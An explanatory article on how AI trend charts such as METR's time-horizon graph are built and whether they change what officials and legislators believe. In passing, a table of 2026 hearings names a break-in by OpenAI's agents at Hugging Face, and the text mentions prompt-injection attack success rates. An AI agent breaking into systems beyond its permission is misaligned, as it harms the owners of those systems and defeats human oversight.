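# Do AI trend charts change what policymakers and the public believe?

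## What are AI trend charts, and what would count as changing a belief?

An AI trend chart plots a measure of AI ability, or of the inputs to AI, against time. Its publishers add a point when a new model comes out, and they usually draw a line through the points to show how fast the measure is growing. Researchers and forecasters made the first ones for their own use. The charts now appear in government reports, legislative hearings and newspapers, often as evidence that AI is advancing quickly and that someone should respond. It is harder to find out whether a chart changed a reader's beliefs than to count how often it is cited, because we would need to know what the reader would have believed without it.

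### The main charts

The best-known chart comes from METR, an American nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own. It shows the length of tasks that leading models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take humans. Admirers have called it "the most important chart in the world". ErnestScribbler (2026) repeats that phrase in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* before analyzing the numbers in detail.

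The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, publishes similar trend figures. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks models could complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months.

Epoch AI, a research group, maintains many data series. Some track inputs, such as chip sales and data centres, and others track ability. The main ability series is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores rank the models, but a newcomer can't tell from a four-point gap what one model can do that another can't.

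Stanford University's AI Index is an annual report with dozens of charts on AI research, investment, legislation, public opinion and ability. The ability charts mostly track models' scores on standard tests (benchmarks), including when models reached human level on them.

METR's chart has an advantage over the others with a lay audience because its vertical axis is in minutes and hours. Everyone has some idea of what an hour's work is, though fewer people know what METR means by it.

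### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI agent's time horizon as the length of task the agent is expected to complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. An agent here is a model with tools and permission to work through many steps. METR usually uses 50% reliability and also reports 80%.

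To measure how long tasks take people, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt them as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, or an expert estimate where METR has no reliable timings. The original chart, from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), used 170 tasks and more than 800 human attempts totalling 2,529 hours. Picking out which of four files is a shell script takes a person three seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another, with only examples to go on, takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a tool that simulates financial trades takes eight hours.

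Next the agents try the same tasks, with six independent runs at each in METR's current procedure, and software scores the results. METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the length of a task to the chance that the agent succeeds:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon, and *β* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon.

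Suppose an agent has a horizon of 60 minutes and a *β* of 0.6 (invented but realistic values). The formula gives it a 77% chance of completing a task that takes a person 15 minutes and a 23% chance of completing one that takes four hours. Its predicted success rate is 80% for 12-minute tasks, so its 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found roughly the same ratio in real data.

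METR then plots each model's horizon against its release date, on a scale where every doubling takes up the same height. Steady exponential growth appears as a straight line on this scale, and the slope of the line gives the doubling time. A quantity that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) in a year. The original estimate was a doubling time of seven months, which implies that horizons were growing by a factor of 2^(12/7), or about 3.3, a year. The best model in that first study, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes.

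Both numbers have changed a lot since then. After METR revised its task set in January 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the revision, estimated growth at about tenfold a year, compared with roughly threefold before 2024. The models then became too capable for the tasks to measure well. Since May 2026, METR's page has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that task set. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer.

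METR responded with a new, longer set of tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays the headline figures from the news site The Information: recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is again about tenfold a year.

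The date you get by extending the line depends heavily on the doubling time. Going from 50 minutes to a working month (167 hours) takes about 7.6 doublings. Counting from the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, a seven-month doubling time puts the working month in the summer of 2029, while a 3.6-month doubling time puts it in the middle of 2027. Two people who fit the line to different stretches of the same data can therefore reach forecasts two years apart.

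A five-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the AI works alone. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate applies to METR's own task set, which is mostly technical, with full instructions and answers that a computer can check, so it does not mean that the AI can do half of everything a person does in five hours. Even within the task set, 50% is an average over very uneven results. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with one of the chart's creators, opens with the question of what METR means when it credits Claude Opus 4.5 with a 50% horizon of just under five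 hours. Critics also dispute how far the measure applies to ordinary work. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis found the doubling time much more robust than the horizons themselves.

### From publication to action

At least seven steps separate a chart on a website from a change in the law: publication, exposure, citation, comprehension, belief change, policy preference and action. Any of them can happen without the next. The table illustrates all seven with an imaginary legislator.

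| Step | What happens | How it can stop there |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | METR posts an updated graph | Nobody in the legislator's office sees it |
| Exposure | An aide comes across the graph in a newsletter | The aide forgets it by lunchtime |
| Citation | The aide puts the graph in a speech | The legislator tells the chamber that AI "can now work alone for a week" |
| Comprehension | She learns that the week is human working time, on technical tasks with checkable answers | She decides that such tasks reveal little about most jobs |
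| Belief change | She now expects AI to do most programming by 2029, where she had expected 2035 | She thinks employers and workers will adapt without new laws |
| Policy preference | She comes to favour compulsory safety testing | No bill reaches her committee |
| Action | She votes for a testing bill | |

The steps are less strictly ordered than they look in a table. A speechwriter can cite a chart without having seen it, and a legislator can vote for the testing bill because her party told her to. So neither a citation nor a vote proves that the earlier steps took place. Citation is the easiest step for researchers to observe, because speeches and reports are public and searchable. To find out whether a belief has changed, researchers have to ask the person.

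It is easy to find people who follow AI closely and understand its trend charts but don't change their beliefs as expected. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, knows METR's graph well enough to compare it with internal figures from OpenAI and Google, and he concludes that extrapolations from it greatly overstate what AI can do in real research work. Seeing the graph again would probably not change his mind. His view is hard to explain for a campaigner who assumes that people doubt rapid progress only because they haven't seen or understood the chart.

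Some people do report changing their minds. In January 2026, when the longest 50% time horizon was about five hours, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted that it would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. Within weeks METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. By early March Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecasts for software already felt much too conservative. The new estimate's 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so she did not take the figure literally, but it still changed her view.

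Cotra's case is strong evidence of a changed belief because she wrote her prediction down before the new data came in. But she is a professional forecaster who works at METR, so her case is weak evidence of how a senator or a voter would react. It also can't show how much of the change the chart caused, since she was following AI through many other sources in the same weeks.

### What it means to use research

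Researchers who study government faced this problem long before AI. In the 1970s, the American sociologist Carol Weiss began asking what officials do with social science, when many of her colleagues complained that officials ignored it. In *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (1979), she distinguished seven meanings of "using" research, which later writers usually group into three.

Instrumental use, the kind researchers tend to hope for, occurs when a finding changes an official's decision. For example, a regulator would be using a chart instrumentally if it shortened the interval between its safety tests from a year to four months because the chart showed AI abilities doubling every four months.

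In conceptual use, research changes how an official understands a problem, with no particular decision in view. This is slower and leaves fewer traces. For example, METR's graph might lead an official who thought of AI as a program that answers questions to ask instead how long a job it can do unsupervised. The official may not remember where the idea came from. Weiss called this the "enlightenment" model and thought it was probably the most common way for social science to enter policy.

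Symbolic use means citing evidence to support a position already held. A legislator who has wanted an AI bill for three years and adds a steep graph to her speech has learned nothing from the graph. Weiss thought research could respectably serve as political ammunition as long as all sides had access to it. A chart used this way may still change listeners' beliefs.

A graph in a committee report might have prompted the committee's recommendation, reflect a gradual change in how its members see the subject, or have been added to support a conclusion they reached years earlier. These cases can look identical from the outside, and asking the members is of limited help. When Weiss interviewed 155 officials who dealt with mental health policy, many said that research influenced their work but struggled to name a study that had changed a decision. She called this gradual influence "knowledge creep".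 People who take in ideas this way are unreliable sources on where the ideas came from, so a study of belief change needs better evidence than their recollections.

### How an experiment isolates a change of belief

If researchers ask people what they think, show them the chart, and ask again, they will count every change in the answers as the chart's effect, including changes that would have happened without it. People may think harder the second time about a question they answered carelessly the first time. Those whose first guess was extreme tend to give a more moderate one when asked again. If days or weeks pass between the two questions, the constant news about AI may also change people's answers.

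A survey experiment deals with this problem by randomly assigning respondents to a treatment group, which sees the chart, or a control group, which doesn't. Both groups answer the same questions. With enough people in each, the groups will be alike on average in age, politics, interest in technology and everything else, including how far their answers drift. The control group's answers can therefore be used to estimate how the treatment group would have answered without the chart, which nobody can observe directly. The difference between the two groups' average answers is the estimated average effect of the chart.

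In a hypothetical case, a person expects human-level AI, meaning AI that can do nearly any mental work a person can, in 2045. This first belief is the person's prior. After seeing a chart that implies 2030, the person answers 2040, a shift of five years. A control group with the same prior, which saw no chart, moves from 2045 to 2043 when asked again. Two years of the person's shift would therefore have occurred without the chart, so the chart's effect is three years.

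Whether three years is a lot depends on how far there was to go. The chart's date lay 15 years from the prior, and the share of that gap which the person closes because of the chart is the learning rate:

$$\text{learning rate} = \frac{(2040 - 2045) - (2043 - 2045)}{2030 - 2045} = \frac{-3}{-15} = 0.2$$

A rate of 0 means the chart made no difference, and a rate of 1 means the person adopted the chart's date. Without the control group, the estimated rate would have been 5/15, or 0.33, which overstates the effect by two thirds.

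The rate can also be read as a measure of how much a person trusts the chart. In the standard statistical model of learning, a person averages the prior and the new information, giving more weight to whichever seems more precise. Under this model, someone with a learning rate of 0.2 gives the prior four times the weight of the chart. If they were unsure of their original date by five years either way, they would be treating the chart as uncertain by ten years either way.

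Dividing by the gap matters when a study compares people with different priors. At a learning rate of 0.2, a chart that implies 2030 moves someone whose prior was 2060 by six years and someone whose prior was 2035 by one. Someone who already expected 2030 doesn't move, however much they trust the chart. A study of well-briefed officials could find almost no average effect because they already believed what the chart implied. Researchers need to record priors to tell whether officials already agreed with the chart or didn't believe it.

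Most real trend charts don't contain a date for human-level AI, which complicates the calculation. METR's graph shows how the length of tasks that models can complete has grown, so the reader has to decide what length would count as human-level and whether the trend will continue until then. A survey can avoid this problem by asking about the charted quantity itself, for instance how long a task the best model will complete at the end of 2027. Extending the line then gives a definite number to compare with the prior. Separate questions can test whether the change carries over to broader beliefs about AI and to policy preferences, since someone can revise a forecast by ten years and still want the same laws.

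The choice of comparison group also determines what the experiment tests. If one group sees a chart and the other sees nothing, any difference in their beliefs could come from the figures alone. To test whether the graph itself persuades people, a study needs a third group that reads the same figures in a sentence.

### Guessing the aim, and forgetting

Random assignment doesn't prevent what psychologists call demand effects, which occur when respondents work out what answer the researcher wants and give it. A study of AI trend charts seems especially prone to them. A respondent gives a date, sees a line rising steeply, and is then asked for a date again, so they can easily guess which way the second answer is meant to move. If one of the three years in the hypothetical case came from a wish to please the researcher, the true effect would be two years and the learning rate 0.13.

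Researchers have several ways to discourage respondents from giving the answers they think the researchers want. They can show the control group a chart on an unrelated subject, so that both groups see a graph and wonder what it is for. They can also ask the follow-up questions days later, in what looks like a separate survey. The direct evidence on the problem is fairly reassuring. For *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (2019), the political scientists Jonathan Mummolo and Erik Peterson reran several well-known kinds of political survey experiment and told some respondents what the researchers expected to find. Across more than 12,000 respondents this made little difference, and even offering money for answers that fitted the hypothesis did not reliably produce them. But those respondents were mostly anonymous people answering online, and a legislator's aide answering questions from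 an organisation that plainly cares about AI has more reason to give the answers it seems to want.

The other threat is that the effect is real but doesn't last. Most survey experiments ask their questions minutes after showing the material. Suppose the researchers in the hypothetical case went back a month later and found the treatment group at 2042 and the control group still at 2043. The effect would have shrunk from three years to one, and the learning rate from 0.2 to 0.07. Alan Gerber and colleagues found a similar decline in a large field experiment on television advertising during the 2006 campaign for governor of Texas. In *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (2011), they reported that the advertisements moved voters strongly but that most of the effect had gone within a week or so.

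Following up with participants costs money, and some don't respond. If the people who found the chart unconvincing are also the ones who ignore the second invitation, the effect will seem to last longer than it did. Showing a chart once also differs from how people in government see these charts. METR's graph reappears every few months with a new, higher point. Repetition might renew an effect that would otherwise fade, or it might lead people to stop looking, and researchers can't find out which from an experiment that shows the chart once.

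## How do official reports use the charts?

The International AI Safety Report is a yearly review created because world leaders at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park wanted a scientific assessment of advanced AI that all their governments could use. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, more than 100 experts contribute, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominate people to a panel that comments on drafts. The report makes no policy recommendations. It is meant to help policymakers understand what AI can do and how fast that is changing, which makes it an obvious place for AI trend charts.

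### From computing power to task length

The first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), appeared in January 2025, two months before METR published its time-horizon chart. It extrapolated an input, the computing power that developers use to train models. If the trend continued, developers would soon train models with about 100 times the computing power used for the largest models of 2023, and by 2030 with about 10,000 times. An official can't easily tell from those numbers what the models would be able to do.

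The writers found a yearly report too slow, so they added two shorter updates in the autumn. *International AI Safety Report 2025: First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), published in October, charts test scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts in over 100 subjects, models from early 2024 scored under 5%, and the best models of August 2025 scored about 26%. A chart based on Epoch AI's data shows the share of problems solved on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems, rising from 41% to over 60% in less than a year. METR's measure appears only in a sentence, which gives a 50% time horizon of over two hours, up from 18 minutes a year earlier. The update also includes less flattering results, but doesn't chart them. The best model completed 12% of a set of open-ended web tasks such as planning a trip, and models' answers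 on SWE-bench Verified overlapped word for word with the benchmark by up to 35%, a sign that they had memorised some of it.

*Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), published in November, covered safeguards. Its trend chart uses figures from AI developers to show how often prompt-injection attacks succeed. These attacks feed a model inputs designed to get around its safeguards. The success rate had fallen slightly over time, but attackers who had ten tries still succeeded about half the time.

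METR's chart itself first appeared in the second full edition, published in February 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). That edition reproduces the 80% success version about 30 pages in, along with three trend charts from Epoch AI.

| Chart in the 2026 edition | Conclusion it supports | Main caveat in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on four hard tests in coding, mathematics and science, 2023 to 2025 | Leading systems match or beat experts on more and more standard tests | Test scores often overstate how useful a system is in practice |
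| Computing power used to train leading models, 2012 to 2025 | Developers could keep up this growth until about 2030 | Investment may dry up, and nobody knows how far more computing power will improve abilities |
| Length of software tasks that AI agents complete at 80% success | If the trend continues, agents will handle tasks lasting several days by 2030 | The test tasks lack the mess of real work, such as incomplete information |
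| Yearly revenue of major AI companies since 2023 | Companies may cut spending if revenue disappoints | Returns on such large investments are uncertain |

The writers don't use METR's line as a forecast. Later in the same section they present four scenarios for 2030 from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They call all four plausible and find little agreement among experts about which is most likely. They give a precedent for each scenario. For stalled progress, it is the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. Someone who reads the whole section should see that a wide range of outcomes is possible and be somewhat wary of assuming that a trend will continue.

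Many officials will read only the report's opening pages, which have the strongest wording, the fewest caveats and no trend chart. Instead, one sentence on a page of key developments says that AI agents "can now reliably complete" some tasks that would take a programmer about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year before. "Reliably" here means 80% of the time. More than 20 pages later, the report explains that this success rate is probably too low for many workplaces to let an agent work on its own.

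### The same trend at different speeds

The half-hour sentence doesn't include a doubling time, but it is easy to work one out. Going from 10 minutes to 30 in a year is a tripling, or about 1.58 doublings:

$$\frac{12 \text{ months}}{\log_2(30/10)} = \frac{12}{1.58} \approx 7.6 \text{ months}$$

Since the starting point was "under" 10 minutes, the true doubling time is a little shorter. If the starting point was nine minutes, the doubling time was 6.9 months. Either way, the sentence fits the chart, whose caption gives about seven months.

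The October update doesn't fit as well. Going from 18 minutes to two hours in a year is 2.74 doublings, or one every 4.4 months. The two documents have the same chair and lead writers, came out four months apart, and both rely on METR's measurements. The different success rates shouldn't matter much, because the 80% and 50% horizons double at the same pace as long as one stays a fixed fraction of the other. The gap more probably comes from comparing just two points a year apart, since the result then depends heavily on which model is at each end.

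The forecast for 2030 depends heavily on the doubling time. Suppose agents could do half-hour tasks at the end of 2025. If that length doubled every seven months, after four years they could do tasks of about 58 hours, which agrees with the 2026 edition's "several days". If it doubled every 4.4 months, they could do tasks of about 960 hours, or nearly six months of full-time work. An official who read only the February edition would have seen only the slower rate. METR's estimate from November 2026, 3.6 months, is closer to the faster one.

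The 2026 edition's figures for computing power are harder to reconcile. A box at the start of the section on 2030 gives a 125-fold increase by then in the computing power behind the largest models. A page later, the main text gives an increase of roughly 3,000-fold by the same year if the current trend continues. Officials could therefore cite the same report for forecasts that differ by a factor of about 25. At the quoted growth rate of five times a year, computing power would grow 125-fold in three years and 3,125-fold in five. The smaller number may come from a more cautious forecast or a later starting date, but the writers don't explain the difference.

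### The AI Security Institute's eight months

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) charts results from its own tests. For the cybersecurity chart in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI applied METR's method to its own tasks and plotted the task length at which models succeed half the time. That length rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. From this and its other charts, AISI concluded that AI abilities are improving rapidly in every area it tests.

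AISI asked readers not to treat its report as a forecast, noted that controlled tests may not reflect real-world use, and explained that experts had estimated how long the cyber tasks take people. But the executive summary is less precise than the body. In the body, eight months is an "estimated upper bound" on the doubling time for task length, so the real pace could be faster. The summary has "roughly every eight months", and a more prominent sentence has "performance in some areas" doubling every eight months. Performance is a vaguer term than task length, and many of AISI's other charts show success rates, which can't double once they pass 50%. Many of the lines also track the best result so far, so they can never fall.

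The staff also used METR's figures to help estimate how far models that anyone can download trail the best private ones (eight months at most, on that measure). For an argument about political persuasion, they used Epoch AI's estimates of computing power in a chart in which larger models are more persuasive in conversation. Few readers of the government report would notice that this chart relies on Epoch's numbers.

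In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* replaced the eight-month figure with a doubling time of 4.7 months since late 2024, this time at 80% success. That is growth of about 5.9 times a year, compared with 2.8 times at the old rate. AISI had reached the new estimate internally in February. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then beat both trends.

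The update explains the weaknesses of such a number more openly than most official documents do. Only six of the tasks take a person eight hours or longer, and the two new models succeeded at nearly all of them. The staff had to limit how much text a model could process on each task, because without the limit success rates were too high to calculate a horizon. The doubling time is more reliable. Leaving out any single model keeps the estimate for the period before Mythos Preview between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Unlike the international report, which avoids practical conclusions, AISI says organisations should invest in basic security now, because attackers will get these abilities as well as defenders.

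### METR's submission to the White House

METR has also sent its trend to a government directly. In early 2025 the Trump administration asked the public what to put in a national AI Action Plan. METR's *Response to Request for Information* (2025), dated 15 March, described the time-horizon research a few days before METR published it. It reported that the time horizon had grown more than 100-fold in five years, from a few seconds to over 30 minutes. Extending that trend implied that AI would handle month-long tasks "at or above the level of human experts" within another five years.

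A reader would have had trouble checking that forecast from the passage alone. Growing 100-fold again from 30 minutes gives 50 hours, a little more than a working week, while a working month requires growth of over 300-fold. The forecast makes sense because "more than 100-fold" meant about 380-fold, the growth that a seven-month doubling time produces in five years, but the passage doesn't give the doubling time. It also mentions "a given level of reliability" without adding that the usual level is 50%, an important omission alongside a comparison with human experts.

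METR used the trend as the first of three reasons for its recommendations. It asked the government to help AI companies guard their models against theft, set standards for measuring dangerous abilities, and prepare for reporting rules and outside oversight in case they become necessary. It also wanted officials to measure how far AI companies were automating their own research.

The White House published the Plan in July 2025. It justifies action by the need to win a global race for AI dominance, and that argument does not visibly use METR's trend. Some of its recommendations resemble METR's. The Plan calls for the government to test advanced models for national security risks and to work with developers to protect their technology from hackers and insiders.

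The resemblance is weak evidence that METR had any influence. The administration received more than 10,000 comments, and others, including Anthropic, had asked for similar things. The Commerce Department also already had an institute that tested models. The lack of a quotation is equally weak evidence that nobody learned anything, given the "knowledge creep" that Weiss described. An administration that preferred to talk about competition also had little reason to print the trend, even if it persuaded somebody. A dated draft without the testing recommendation, followed by a staff memo that cited METR's trend as a reason to add it, would be much stronger evidence of influence than any comparison of the finished texts.

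### Shared reference points, and who absorbs them

Governments hope these reports will give people common facts to argue from. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes AISI's report as a "shared evidence base" for government, industry and researchers. The *Preliminary Report* of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, released in July 2026, was meant to give governments a common scientific starting point for talks in Geneva that month.

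This hope has some basis, because a shared measure can improve an argument even if neither side changes its mind about AI. AISI could compare its doubling time of 4.7 months for cyber tasks with 4.2 months for METR's software tasks only because it had adopted METR's method. Two officials who disagree about whether task length doubles every four months or every eight can check the data to see who is closer. They would have nothing to check if one just thought progress was "fast" and the other thought the talk was "hype".

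A fairly small group of people decides which charts become reference points. AISI provides part of the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report. The writing group for the 2026 edition includes Anson Ho of Epoch AI, which supplied three of the report's trend charts, and Nestor Maslej of Stanford, who has edited the AI Index. Bengio, who chairs the report, also co-signed the message that accompanied the UN panel's report. This overlap isn't improper, since these people know the data, but an official who sees METR's trend in several documents may mistake it for several pieces of evidence. AISI's cyber results add some independent evidence because AISI ran those tests itself, while the International AI Safety Report adds none by reproducing METR's chart.

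The writers' choices also affect which parts of AI seem to have a trend. Software tasks have a clear unit and several years of results, so the writers plot them as a line. In the October update, Bengio and colleagues reported the poor results on web tasks and simulated office work as single numbers. Readers will probably remember the rising line better, though it covers a narrower range of work.

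It is also unclear how much readers take in. The UK minister Kanishka Narayan and the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw wrote forewords to the 2026 edition, and neither mentioned a figure from its trend charts. Narayan linked the report to trust, adoption and prosperity, and Vaishnaw linked it to inclusion and fair access to computing power and data. Forewords are ceremonial, and ministers rarely draft them alone, so they are poor evidence of what the ministers took in. But they do show that a politician can endorse a report full of trend charts while restating existing priorities.

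The British factsheet is more specific about use. It says that the government will use AISI's report to inform policy decisions, and that the findings feed into its daily work with AI companies and national security partners. These statements describe plans and a process, but don't identify anyone who changed their mind. Ministers have since quoted AISI in debate, which doesn't show that their views changed either. The report's effect on officials would be especially hard to measure. *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that AISI had previously shared its results mainly inside government and with AI companies, so the officials who follow AI most closely may have seen the numbers, and changed their views, before the report was published.

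Counting citations in policy documents wouldn't solve the problem, because an organization can cite a report for something it already believed. METR's submission quotes the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report on how developers use AI to build more AI, but METR almost certainly knew already that AI was speeding up AI research. Readership figures would be a little more useful, since they measure exposure, but people don't always read what they download.

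The international report's advisory panel would be a better place to look for changed beliefs. Governments nominate its members, who read and comment on drafts. The organisers could send the draft to a random half of the panel a week early, then ask everyone how long a software task they expect AI to complete in two years. With a few dozen members, the test would detect only a large effect. Panel members also know more about AI than most of the officials the report is for, so the result might not apply to those officials.

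## What happens when the charts reach a legislature?

In a legislature, a trend chart competes for attention with accidents, job losses, famous scientists and worried constituents. The table lists eight sessions from 2026, five in the US Congress and three in the House of Lords, Britain's unelected upper chamber. The selection leans towards sessions where a trend was likely to come up, so it can't show how often legislators hear about trends.

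| Date | Session | Main evidence or concern |
|---|---|---|
| 8 January | Lords debate on keeping advanced AI under control | A warning from the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service |
| 26 January | Lords questions on regulating superintelligent AI | The government's unfulfilled promise to regulate |
| 29 January | Lords debate on an international moratorium | Warnings from scientists and heads of AI companies |
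| 16 April | US House roundtable on AI and American power | Members' own fears, and Anthropic's Mythos model |
| 4 June | US House hearing on AI and cybersecurity | Mythos, China and a new executive order |
| 11 June | US Senate Banking Committee hearing | Studies of productivity, jobs and wages, in Will Rinehart's testimony |
| 16 September | Private briefing for US senators | A break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI company Hugging Face |
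| 30 September | US Senate hearing, "Rogue AI" | The same break-in |

### Was Mythos a surprise?

The clearest use of a trend came on 4 June, when Chris Meserole testified before the House subcommittee on cybersecurity. Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Two months earlier, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company shared it with only about 50 firms. Meserole said that such abilities had not appeared suddenly.

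*Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) relies mainly on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems that also appears in the international report's charts. In early 2025, researchers extended the trend in scores and forecast that the best models would rise from roughly 60% to 87% within a year. The leading models at the start of 2026 scored around 80%, and Anthropic reported 93% for Mythos. Meserole called the forecast "largely on point" and said Mythos scored only slightly above it.

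Whether 93% counts as a jump depends on the scale. A score can't pass 100%, so gains near the top look small. But progress sped up sharply when measured by the share of problems that the best models failed, which halved over 2025, from about 40% to 20%, and then fell to 7% within a few months. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can repair ordinary software, which is a related but different skill from breaking into it.

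AISI's May update provided more direct evidence, placing Mythos and GPT-5.5 above both of AISI's trends for cyber tasks. That counts against Meserole's claim, though not decisively, because AISI had too few hard tasks left to measure the two models precisely. Meserole cited AISI's evaluation of GPT-5.5 but not these trends.

He also listed security flaws that AI had found in real software. An AI agent found one in SQLite, a widely used database, in the summer of 2024. Researchers at Berkeley found 15 previously unknown flaws in the late spring of 2025, and Google's Big Sleep agent had found about 20 by that August. These numbers come from different teams using different methods, so they suggest growth but don't measure its rate.

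Another witness, Jack Cable, who runs a software security company, gave figures that fit a smooth trend less well. The committee published his written statement in the same file as Joyce (2026), *Testimony of Sandra Joyce*. He reported that Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox browser that it credited Mythos with finding, after finding 22 with Anthropic's earlier model Opus 4.6. But the developers of Curl, a common open-source program, reported just one new flaw found by Mythos. Cable thought the evidence was mixed on whether each new model would find many more flaws.

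In the transcript by Hendrix (2026), *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*, no member mentioned the claim that Mythos was on trend during the first round of questions or most of the second. This may be partly because Meserole's spoken statement referred to "empirical forecasts from over a year ago" without giving any scores, so members who hadn't read his testimony heard no figures.

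Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, said Mythos could help with cyberattacks in a way no earlier tool could, which is nearly the opposite of Meserole's point. Some of the world's largest financial institutions had told him in recent weeks that Mythos found thousands of flaws they hadn't known about. A bank's account of flaws in its own systems is probably more persuasive to a legislator than a benchmark score.

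Magaziner may have prepared his remarks before he heard Meserole, and members had only five minutes each, so their silence doesn't show that they rejected the trend. The testimony also came too late to influence the main policy under discussion, an executive order that President Trump had signed two days earlier. The order told officials to develop classified tests of AI's cyber abilities and a voluntary scheme for early government access to new models. Delia Ramirez, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said models like Mythos had led the president to admit that AI carried security risks.

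Meserole said policymakers had "relatively low" awareness of where AI's cyber abilities were heading, though he cited no survey. His impression is plausible, since his job includes informing governments, but it also supported his request for stronger channels between AI companies and officials.

### One line, opposite conclusions

Meserole thought that because the new abilities followed a predictable trend, governments could build on existing ways of sharing information instead of setting up new institutions. He also called the general surprise a "wake-up call", since the trend would continue.

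These positions are consistent, because a model can be close to the trend line and still be dangerous if the line has risen high enough. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, a model that lands exactly on the line in two years will handle cyber tasks about 34 times as long as those today's models can handle. Anyone who trusts the line should expect such a model, but it would still endanger a rural hospital with old software.

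METR had used its own trend mainly to raise concern. In its 2025 comments to the White House, it forecast that AI would complete month-long tasks, then warned that AI's growing skill at AI research could create a "very destabilizing" feedback loop. Unlike METR, which focused on where the trend was heading, Meserole stressed that the newest models were close to the trend line.

Which of these matters more depends on how quickly institutions can adapt, which a chart of AI ability doesn't measure. A predictable trend will calm someone who thinks hospitals and water companies can secure their systems within a year, but frighten someone who thinks they need five. A model far above the trend line is just as open to interpretation, since it could be a sign that progress is accelerating or an odd result that later models don't repeat.

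A second example from the June hearing concerned China. Vince Fong, a California Republican, asked what leverage China would gain if the rest of the world built on its models. Meserole replied that foreign models used to take 12 to 18 months to match leading American ones and now took about four to six. He linked the shrinking gap to distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. He also suggested that antitrust law was stopping American companies from discussing how to prevent distillation.

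Cable similarly estimated that the best openly downloadable models were three to six months behind the leaders, but he drew a very different lesson. Since capable models would spread anyway, he considered it "generally futile" to restrict them, and wanted the government to support American open models and more secure software. Fong then asked whether the country needed a strategy for such models. That came close to building on a trend, though he asked only about the policy and not about the figures.

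### What Congress heard instead

Members of Congress don't seem to need a chart to believe AI is moving fast. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news report on the website of Representative Dave Min, describes a House Oversight subcommittee's roundtable on 16 April. Min, a California Democrat, expected people across the country to feel AI's effects "very soon" and feared a revolution if Congress didn't prepare. Maxwell Frost of Florida imagined that if Congress failed to act, it would find in ten years that "the house is on fire". Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked the invited experts whether the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, didn't think AI would kill everyone but wanted the government to fund safety research seriously.

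The experts all emphasised AI's growing abilities. The article gives no growth figures, though the experts may have cited some that the reporter left out. Many of the members' worries had little to do with the speed of progress. A doubling time doesn't help a legislator decide whether to ban AI pornography that uses a real person's likeness, or whether federal workers should put sensitive data into chatbots.

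The roundtable qualifies Meserole's complaint about low awareness. A member can be convinced that AI is advancing quickly without knowing any of the numbers. A chart might make that member's belief more precise without making it stronger.

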